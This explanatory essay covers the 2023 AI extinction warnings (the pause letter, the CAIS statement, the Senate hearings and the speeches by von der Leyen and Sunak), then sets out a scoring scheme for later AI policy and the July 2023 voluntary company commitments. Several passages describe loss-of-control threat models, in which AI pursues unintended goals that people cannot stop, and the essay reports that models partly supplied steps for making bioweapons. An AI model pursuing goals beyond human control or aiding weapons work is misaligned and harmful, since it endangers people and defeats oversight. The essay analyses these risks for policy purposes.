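# The AI extinction warnings of 2023 and the policy that followed

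## The warnings of 2023 and who gave them

In 2023 many of the people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warned publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. An open letter in March asked companies to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. In May the heads of three leading AI companies joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Executives and professors testified before a US Senate subcommittee in May and July. By the end of October the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had repeated the May statement in major speeches.

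The warnings concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that computation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* puts the figure for Google's language model PaLM at about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the same as its estimate for a human brain over its first 30 years. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and lawmakers later used training compute as a rough indicator of what a model can do.

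Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. People who take it seriously usually worry about one of two routes. Someone might use a capable model to make a weapon, such as an engineered virus. Or a system that outperforms people at most tasks might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Researchers call this second route loss of control.

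### The pause letter

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4, its most capable model up to then. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March. The institute is a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Newspapers first covered the letter on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers.

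The institute wrote that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that companies were racing to build models that no one, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. It said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for larger possible effects. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that this point had arrived.

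The letter asked all AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If they did not do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also listed longer-term policies. The institute stressed that it did not want to stop AI research in general, and named human cloning and the modification of inheritable human genes among the technologies that societies had already chosen to hold back. The letter's text does not contain the word "extinction". The closest it comes is a question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

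The letter's central term, "more powerful than GPT-4", stayed vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred instead to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a small model with better training can outperform a bigger one.

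The best-known signer was Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also listed Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. The letter was aimed at the major AI developers, but none of their executives had signed it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted two months later.

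Some early signatures were hoaxes, including those in the names of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify new names. Its page now shows 31,810 signatures.

### Why early signers signed

Some people may have signed without expecting AI to kill everyone. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, looked into this in the weeks after the letter came out. They were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and did the work for a course. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke with 21 people, including active researchers, retired academics,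 law professors and chief executives.

Almost none of the respondents had signed the letter in the hope of a six-month pause, and most did not agree with its more apocalyptic scenarios. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway to get someone's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Winfield said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Others wanted the public to notice.

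When Struckman and Kupiec asked people what worried them, the answers were mostly about the present or near future: disinformation, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs, military use, and the power of a few large companies. A minority worried about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build systems beyond GPT-4.

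The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people emailed replied, so the interviews cannot show what share of all signers held any given view. Struckman and Kupiec also put the letter's signatures at over 50,000, far above the institute's own figure. But they let every interviewee approve how the paper presented them, and the range of motives is hard to dismiss. Despite their different motives, the respondents all wanted slower development and some regulation. A politician who took the letter as a demand for action on AI in general would have understood many of its signers correctly.

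### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Seven weeks after the letter became news, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee opened a series of hearings on AI. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, began by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the AI industry's methods.

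The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records an odd exchange in the first round of questions. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Without pausing for an answer, Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called that effect "my biggest nightmare" and asked Altman what his was.

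Altman answered that the effect on jobs would be significant but hard to predict, that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and that the jobs of the future would be better than those of today. Blumenthal asked Montgomery next, and she talked about training workers. Marcus then returned to the quotation, remarking that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When Blumenthal gave him a chance to respond, Altman said, "My worst fears are that we cause significant [...] harm to the world." He added that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He did not say how the harm would come about, and he did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that did.

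The rest of the questioning suggests why the subject drew so little attention. Blumenthal listed dangers including disinformation, housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the panel, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, then asked about voter manipulation and the trade in personal data. The senators did take the witnesses seriously. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman proposed licences for the most capable models, Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and Marcus favoured a new agency with a global counterpart.

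### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with a list of signatories. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed by that day. This time the signatories included industry leaders such as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as senior people from Microsoft. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton head the list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had left Google earlier that month to speak more freely about the dangers. Bill Gates also signed, as did the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben,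 the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, and professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, but noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun, the third winner of the award that Hinton and Bengio shared, had not signed either.

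Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, deliberately kept the text to 22 words. People who agreed that AI might be extremely dangerous disagreed about how it might be dangerous, and even more about what to do. A long list of proposals would have given each of them something to reject. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks told Roose, because that "dilutes the message". Hendrycks said that many in the industry had voiced such worries only in private, and that the statement was their "coming-out". The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, gave another aim, which was to bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without looking foolish.

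Because it is so short, the sentence contains no request that a government could grant or refuse, and it leaves open how AI would cause extinction, how likely that is and when it might happen. An executive could sign it without changing anything. Its claim is also much narrower than the March letter's. Anyone who signed it endorsed the word "extinction", whereas the March signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had mostly endorsed a general sense of caution.

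### The Senate hearing of 25 July

By the subcommittee's July hearing, its chair, Senator Blumenthal, was mentioning extinction in his opening remarks. According to the transcript, another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told the witnesses that they had given fact-based accounts of the dangers, "potentially even human extinction". He said the image of an intelligent machine out of control was what held the attention of people in Connecticut. He still warned about jobs, saying, "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs".

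All three witnesses had signed the May statement, but they described different dangers. Amodei sorted the risks by time. Bias and misinformation were already here, misuse of more capable models would come next, and in the long run autonomous models might threaten humanity. He concentrated on misuse, particularly in biology. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it, and found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that if the trend continued, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

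Bengio also said that many researchers, himself included, now believed human-level AI could arrive within a few years or decades, after previously thinking it was decades or even centuries away. He worried that it might arrive in about five years, because protective measures would take longer than that to prepare.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave the most direct account of loss of control. He had worked for a decade on how humans can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. A system pursues its goal as its designers wrote it down, even if they left out something important, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks, for example, learned to manipulate their users. Russell argued that the problem is worse with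 large language models, because their developers do not know what goals the models have picked up from imitating people.

Blumenthal then opened the questions by asking each witness about threats to the 2024 election.

### Heads of government

Within days of the May statement, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it on Twitter and said the government was "looking very carefully at this". The tone in Washington changed too. A few months earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the notion of extinction from AI. President Joe Biden's administration now had a national plan for AI research that called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A research plan, however,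 carries much less weight than a public statement by a president.

The clearest adoption of the warning came in the State of the Union address that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 13 September 2023. She said AI would improve healthcare and help with climate change, but nobody should underestimate "the very real threats". She then quoted the extinction statement word for word, as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023). She relied on the signers' authority, giving no probability or mechanism for the danger, and moved on to Europe's AI law and the idea of a global scientific panel.

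Sunak went further in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The prime minister said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). Unlike von der Leyen, he also named a way AI could cause extinction. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) quotes him on humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a "superintelligence", a system far more capable than any person. But he opened the speech by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, according to the official text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that he told the audience the risks were nothing to lose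 sleep over.

### The critics and the signers' answer

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose research the pause letter cited. The first work in its notes is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell on the dangers of large language models, which it calls "stochastic parrots" because they produce plausible text without understanding it. The four replied on 31 March. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They objected partly because they thought talk of powerful digital minds moves attention from the companies responsible to the machines. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by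 DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, calls harms from AI "real and present" and attributes them to what people and companies do with automated systems.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, similarly complained in *Large Scale AI Models* that both excitement and alarm in the public conversation distracted from the discrimination, security flaws and environmental costs of models that a few firms controlled. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, thought that even people worried about human survival were wrong to emphasize human-level machines. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI in its present form could already make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous by influencing people's decisions about them.

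Tegmark answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors' support for the letter. Hendrycks defended planning for events that look unlikely but would be devastating. After the May statement, the Center for AI Safety argued that the same rules often address both camps' concerns. Making developers legally liable for the harm their systems do, for example, would cover both copyright infringement and chemical weapons. The center also endorsed several proposals from AI ethics researchers.

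That answer works well where one law can cover both kinds of harm. It works less well for research money and parliamentary time, because whatever goes to one harm is unavailable for the other. But interviews with early signers suggest the split between the camps was smaller than the public quarrel implied, since many signers were worried about disinformation and lost jobs. Present harms were also unlikely to be neglected in the exchanges between Blumenthal and the witnesses, because Blumenthal, as chair, had turned a question about the survival of humanity into one about employment.

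Other critics charged that the warnings were advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. "Doomsaying is great marketing," one wrote in the science magazine Undark, and the columnist Brian Merchant had made the same point about Altman in the Los Angeles Times in March. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a political motive, recalling that social media companies had asked for regulation and then gained a say in writing it. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who objected that the May statement asked for no pause and steered policymakers towards risk mitigation while OpenAI was funding its own projects on how to govern AI.

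Some signers may have had commercial motives. Altman was selling the technology. Musk, who signed the pause letter in March, was reportedly backing a rival to ChatGPT soon afterwards, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, although Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Commercial motives explain much less about why emeritus professors, climate scientists and arms control specialists signed, or why Hinton did, having given up a post at Google. They also don't fit well with the pause letter, which asked the leading companies to stop their most valuable work and got almost no signatures from them. The signers' motives don't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from saying something true.

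The suspicion persisted into 2026. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post for a blunder or calculated fear marketing. It came weeks before a planned share sale that, according to the article, could value the company at $2 trillion. Hinton's own estimate, which was not tied to a share sale, is 10% to 20%.

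## What the warnings asked for and how to test what followed

The request list consists of the ten requests in the warnings of spring 2023 that were specific enough to compare with later events. Eight come from the pause letter and two from witnesses at the Senate hearing of 16 May. Most of the letter's requests are only a few words long, so almost any government could claim to have met them. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief dated 12 April, supplies much of the missing detail.

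### The eight requests in the pause letter

The main request was a pause of at least six months, or a government moratorium in its place. The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". It suggested in its FAQ that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of compute.

Those conditions matter because a company may stop training for its own reasons. When Senator Hawley raised the letter at the May hearing, Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. This gap in one company's schedule did not meet the letter's conditions for a pause, and Altman rejected a "calendar-clock pause" in favor of safety standards that a model must meet. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, took it "spiritually, not literally".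 He preferred to delay the public release of new models until their developers had made a good case that the models were safe.

The letter asked companies to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Protocols that companies write while training continues can count towards the letter's separate request for auditing, but not towards its request for a pause.

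The letter also called for new regulators dedicated to AI. The Future of Life Institute pointed to a 2021 blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek as a guide to their powers. The agency he proposed would decide which advanced systems fall under its supervision, require companies to report on them and assess their effects, and act against the risks it found. A body that only gives advice, or tests models only when companies agree, falls well short of that.

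The witnesses and senators disagreed about whether a new agency would help. Montgomery said existing regulators could act in their own fields. Hawley expected the industry to capture any new agency, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

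The request to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power rests on the facts that training the most advanced models took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that governments can measure computing power more easily than talent or algorithms. The institute wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of compute only after a developer had completed a risk assessment. It also wanted chip suppliers and cloud companies to check who their customers were, and chips to have built-in software that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. A duty to report large training runs would meet only part of these requests.

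The letter proposed provenance and watermarking to tell real content from synthetic content and to trace leaked models. The institute's brief, written a few weeks after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, recommended that governments require developers to build an identifying mark into each model. Leaks became a smaller concern once Meta began publishing its models for anyone to download, so synthetic content matters most for scoring. For that, the institute wanted standards that would let a reasonable person tell whether something online was synthetic or altered, and laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots.

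The institute was more specific about auditing and certification. Before release, accredited independent auditors would have to certify general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Auditors would check, among other things, whether a model could help someone make weapons. The developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained. The institute contrasted this with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, which lets an organisation "accept" the risks it creates for other people.

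The letter asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", and the institute's brief specified strict liability for the developers of general-purpose systems. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that the product caused the harm but not that the maker was careless. The institute also wanted developers and the businesses that deploy their models to share responsibility, so that a victim could claim the full amount from either. Montgomery told the senators that IBM favoured a standard of reasonable care, which would protect a careful company even if its system hurt someone.

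The institute asked for public money only for technical safety research, so a large budget for AI research in general doesn't meet the request. It cited an estimate, which it acknowledged was probably low, that only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on making AI safe, while private investment in AI came to nearly $100 billion in 2022. If governments set up national AI laboratories, as advisers in Britain and the United States had proposed, the institute wanted at least 25% of the laboratories' resources to go to safety.

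The letter's last request, for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, is the hardest to test. The brief makes no recommendation on it. The closest thing to a concrete proposal is in Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which mentions OpenAI's funding of research into modernised unemployment insurance and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. To meet the request, a government would at a minimum need to give a body or programme dedicated funding to deal with AI's effects on jobs or democracy.

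### The two requests from the Senate hearing

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness at the May hearing for two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration carries out for medicines, before any system was widely released.

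A licensing law has to define which models need a licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as training methods improved. He thought it would be more accurate to go by what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects from licensing.

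Altman asked for less in writing than he did in person. He proposed that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration lets a government know that a model exists, whereas licensing lets it refuse permission. The request list uses his stronger, in-person version, so registration alone only partly meets the request.

Altman and Marcus both supported an international body but had different models in mind. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Marcus suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but focused on AI safety. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a shared account of the science but cannot tell them what to do.

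Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues made the proposal more specific in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Their proposal is a demanding standard for judging later summits and scientific panels.

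### Why the extinction statement is not on the list

The extinction statement contains no request, so it cannot be scored. Making extinction risk "a global priority" might mean a treaty, a research budget or a speech. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its introduction that the statement aimed to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In its press release, the center quoted Hendrycks calling for guardrails, institutions and the level of effort the world had put into preventing nuclear war, but he did not say which institutions or what they should do.

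People who accept the statement can support opposite policies. Miotti (2025) cites it in *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the British AI summit of November 2023, when arguing for a worldwide cap on training compute. The cap would be 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the paper describes as around the size of ChatGPT, and only a single international project could exceed it. Altman signed the same statement eight days after he and his OpenAI colleagues wrote that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", a view on which a global compute cap might be a mistake.

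The statement may still have had an effect, for example by making officials more willing to discuss extinction. Finding out whether it did requires evidence about causes, which a count of measures does not provide.

### Six tests

Six questions, taken in order, decide what a measure is worth:

1. Did a government, company or international body adopt it between 22 March 2023 and 30 May 2025?
2. Does it match one of the ten requests?
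3. Is it binding?
4. Does it have money or staff?
5. Did the people responsible carry it out?
6. Is it still in force?

The two-year window runs from the date of the pause letter to two years after the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute had said that its policy requests would take longer than six months, and legislatures often need a year or more to pass a law. A longer window would include more laws that were slow to pass, but also more measures with other causes, such as the release of newer models.

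A measure counts only if it falls within the window and matches a request, regardless of how useful it is. A single law can count towards several requests if it has a separate provision for each.

A binding measure is a rule that someone outside government must obey and that an authority can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government with no legal penalty for breaking it. Not every request requires a binding measure. For example, a well-funded programme can meet a request for safety research by providing money and researchers.

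Whether a measure is in force needs a separate answer for 30 May 2025 and for December 2026, because a government may repeal a rule or a law may take effect between those dates.

### The score

Each request scores 0 if nothing relevant happened, 1 if the best result was partial or voluntary, and 2 if a binding or funded measure that meets the core of the request is in force. The score is based on the best measure by any government or international body, so a request can score 2 for a measure that applies in Europe but not in the United States. Companies' actions also count if the request was addressed to them, as the pause was.

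| Request | What earns 1 | What earns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or moratorium | A public halt by some leading developers, or a limited government restriction | A verifiable halt of at least six months by all leading developers, or an enforced moratorium |
| Dedicated regulator | A body that advises, or that tests models with companies' consent | A staffed authority that can demand information and punish breaches |
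| Tracking of models and computing clusters | Voluntary reports, or a duty that covers only one of the two | An enforceable duty that covers both |
| Provenance and watermarking | Voluntary labels or technical standards | An enforceable duty to mark synthetic content |
| Auditing and certification | Voluntary outside tests, or compulsory tests by the developer itself | Compulsory independent certification before release |
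| Liability | A law that covers only some harms or requires proof of carelessness | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose models |
| Public funding of safety research | A small or one-off programme | A lasting programme that is spending its budget |
| Institutions for disruption | A study, a task force or a new duty for an existing body | A body or programme with its own budget for AI's effects on jobs or democracy |
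| Licensing | Registration above a threshold | A licence that a government can refuse or withdraw |
| International body | A scientific panel, a network or regular summits | An authority that can inspect and require audits |

The highest possible total is 20. Ten promises would score the same as five laws, so the number of 2s matters more than the total.

Whether promises deserve any credit can be disputed. Miotti argues that company safety policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, which reverses the usual practice in dangerous industries. The companies also judge their own compliance with these policies, and can drop them if they think a competitor is more dangerous. Before the British summit, Miotti sorted its possible outcomes into three grades and put one with only voluntary measures in the lowest, "insufficient".

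There is still a reasonable case for giving a voluntary promise one point. OpenAI described voluntary steps by companies as the start of a path towards national rules and then an international authority, and a scale that gave promises zero could not show whether anyone had taken that first step. The point records only that somebody made a relevant promise, whether or not it reduced the danger.

### Four hard cases

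The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, inside the window, but the duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after the window closed on 30 May. A law that has been adopted but whose duties do not yet apply earns 1 point at the end of the window, because getting a law passed is the hardest part of lawmaking. It can earn 2 at the later date if the duties then apply and an authority can enforce them.

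A proposed rule is different because the government can abandon it without repealing anything. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) closely resembles the letter's request for tracking, since it covers both advanced models and large computing clusters. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes a duty to send the bureau quarterly reports and answer follow-up questions. The bureau published the proposal in September 2024. It relied mainly on an executive order by President Biden and on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The proposal scores 0 because the bureau never made the rule final and no company had to report under it. Any reports that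 companies had to make directly under the executive order need a separate score.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name alone does not change its score, which depends on whether the staff, budget and work continued, and whether the institute dropped any of the work that had earned it points. Safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually have no power to block a release, so one can earn 2 points for publicly funded safety research but only 1 as a regulator.

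The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, passes several of the tests because it became law in the window, is binding, and deals with a harm that AI has made much worse. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But it scores 0 because it does not require anyone to label synthetic images, which the request for provenance called for, and it places duties on the people who post the images and the websites that host them rather than making AI developers liable. Many of the early signers who told Struckman and Kupiec that they worried about present harms might well have welcomed the act, but the pause letter did not ask for it.

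### Three common mistakes

One mistake is to count announcements as spending. A minister may announce a sum for AI that covers several years, includes money from an earlier budget and goes mostly to computers for general research. News outlets can report the same money again when parliament approves it and when an agency awards the grants. The score should include only the part that reaches safety research. The 25% share that the Future of Life Institute asked for is a helpful check because it separates the safety budget from the wider AI budget.

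Another mistake is to treat promises as rules. A company may promise to test its models in the same words as a law, but a regulator usually cannot punish it for breaking the promise. It is also a mistake to assume that a formal rule will have much effect. Marcus warned the senators about regulation that was "more like greenwashing", in which nothing really happens except that small companies can no longer afford to compete. The test of whether anyone carried out a measure is meant to catch such rules.

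The third mistake is to treat older projects as responses to the warnings, which is easy to do because so much work on AI policy was already under way. The Future of Life Institute's brief mentions the draft EU AI Act, Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the October 2022 US controls on chip exports. The institute had also supported the EU law and a related liability directive before it published its letter. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the letter's date, the institute cited UNESCO's call for faster progress on its AI ethics principles as a sign that the letter was already helping, though UNESCO's member states had adopted those principles in 2021.

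An older project, such as the AI Act, can still count if a government completed it within the window. But the European Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so its adoption is weak evidence of the warnings' influence. Whatever lawmakers added, removed or sped up after March 2023 is better evidence.

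## What companies did: no pause, and voluntary commitments

No leading AI company paused. The six months that the pause letter asked for ended in September 2023, and none of the major developers had announced a halt by then. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that companies were "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems and could not or would not say when they might slow down. Marcus said he had seen "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". Half a year later, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in training infrastructure. The institute was hardly neutral, but its account is credible on this point because it had good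 reason to claim any slowdown as its own success.

The companies' releases also suggest that they did not pause. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and said it was already training a successor, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2 the same month. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and updated version of GPT-4, and Musk's new company xAI released its first chatbot, Grok. Google released Gemini in December. Several of these models were no more powerful than GPT-4, so their makers could have trained them without going against the letter. Gemini is the clearest exception, because Google was working on it during the proposed six-month pause and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

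On 13 April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT by video link that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He was correcting an early version of the letter, which he said had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He gave the Senate a similar answer a month later. Both statements described only a gap in one company's schedule, though it looked a little like a pause. OpenAI had waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, so a long gap before the next big training run may have been normal for the company.

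Altman thought the letter was aimed at the wrong thing. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out. The criticism was fair, because a developer can make an existing model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools, without a larger training run. His remark also meant that OpenAI was still extending what its systems could do.

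### Why no company would stop alone

A company that pauses while its rivals continue hurts its own business and may not make anyone safer. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett estimated that a developer could lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, along with its place in the market. They thought companies might accept that risk only if their main competitors paused too. Competition can also lower everyone's standards. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. A cautious company might therefore conclude that pausing would only give the lead to a less cautious one.

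This is a good argument against one company pausing alone, but the letter had asked for a joint pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback. Under a moratorium, no company would have had to trust its rivals. No government imposed one, so governments share responsibility for the failure to pause.

A joint pause might have broken competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals in both the European Union and the United States. Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts might not accept public safety as a defence. They also doubted that concern for their reputations alone would make companies keep to a deal if a highly profitable model appeared during the pause. They suggested that developers could make separate promises without discussing them, or all hire the same independent auditor. The auditor would test every company's models and, if it found a sufficiently dangerous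 capability in one, tell the other companies to stop work on similar models. In the longer run, they wanted a law to require this.

Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, a failed test would trigger the pause, rather than a date as in the letter. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Another common objection was that a pause would let China catch up. Alaga and Schuett considered this overblown, partly because American export controls limited China's access to chips and partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The second reason soon looked weaker, when the Chinese developer Zhipu joined other companies in signing commitments on frontier models in May 2024.

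Three years after the letter, the means for a joint slowdown still did not exist. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop those means (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, but they wanted the world to have the option. This suggests that the coordination problem was more than an excuse, and that nobody had done much to solve it.

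### The White House commitments

What the companies offered instead was a set of promises. On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. The White House fact sheet, available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in an online archive of AI policy documents, groups them under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to:

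- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report security flaws
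- develop watermarks or other ways for users to tell when content is AI-generated
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses
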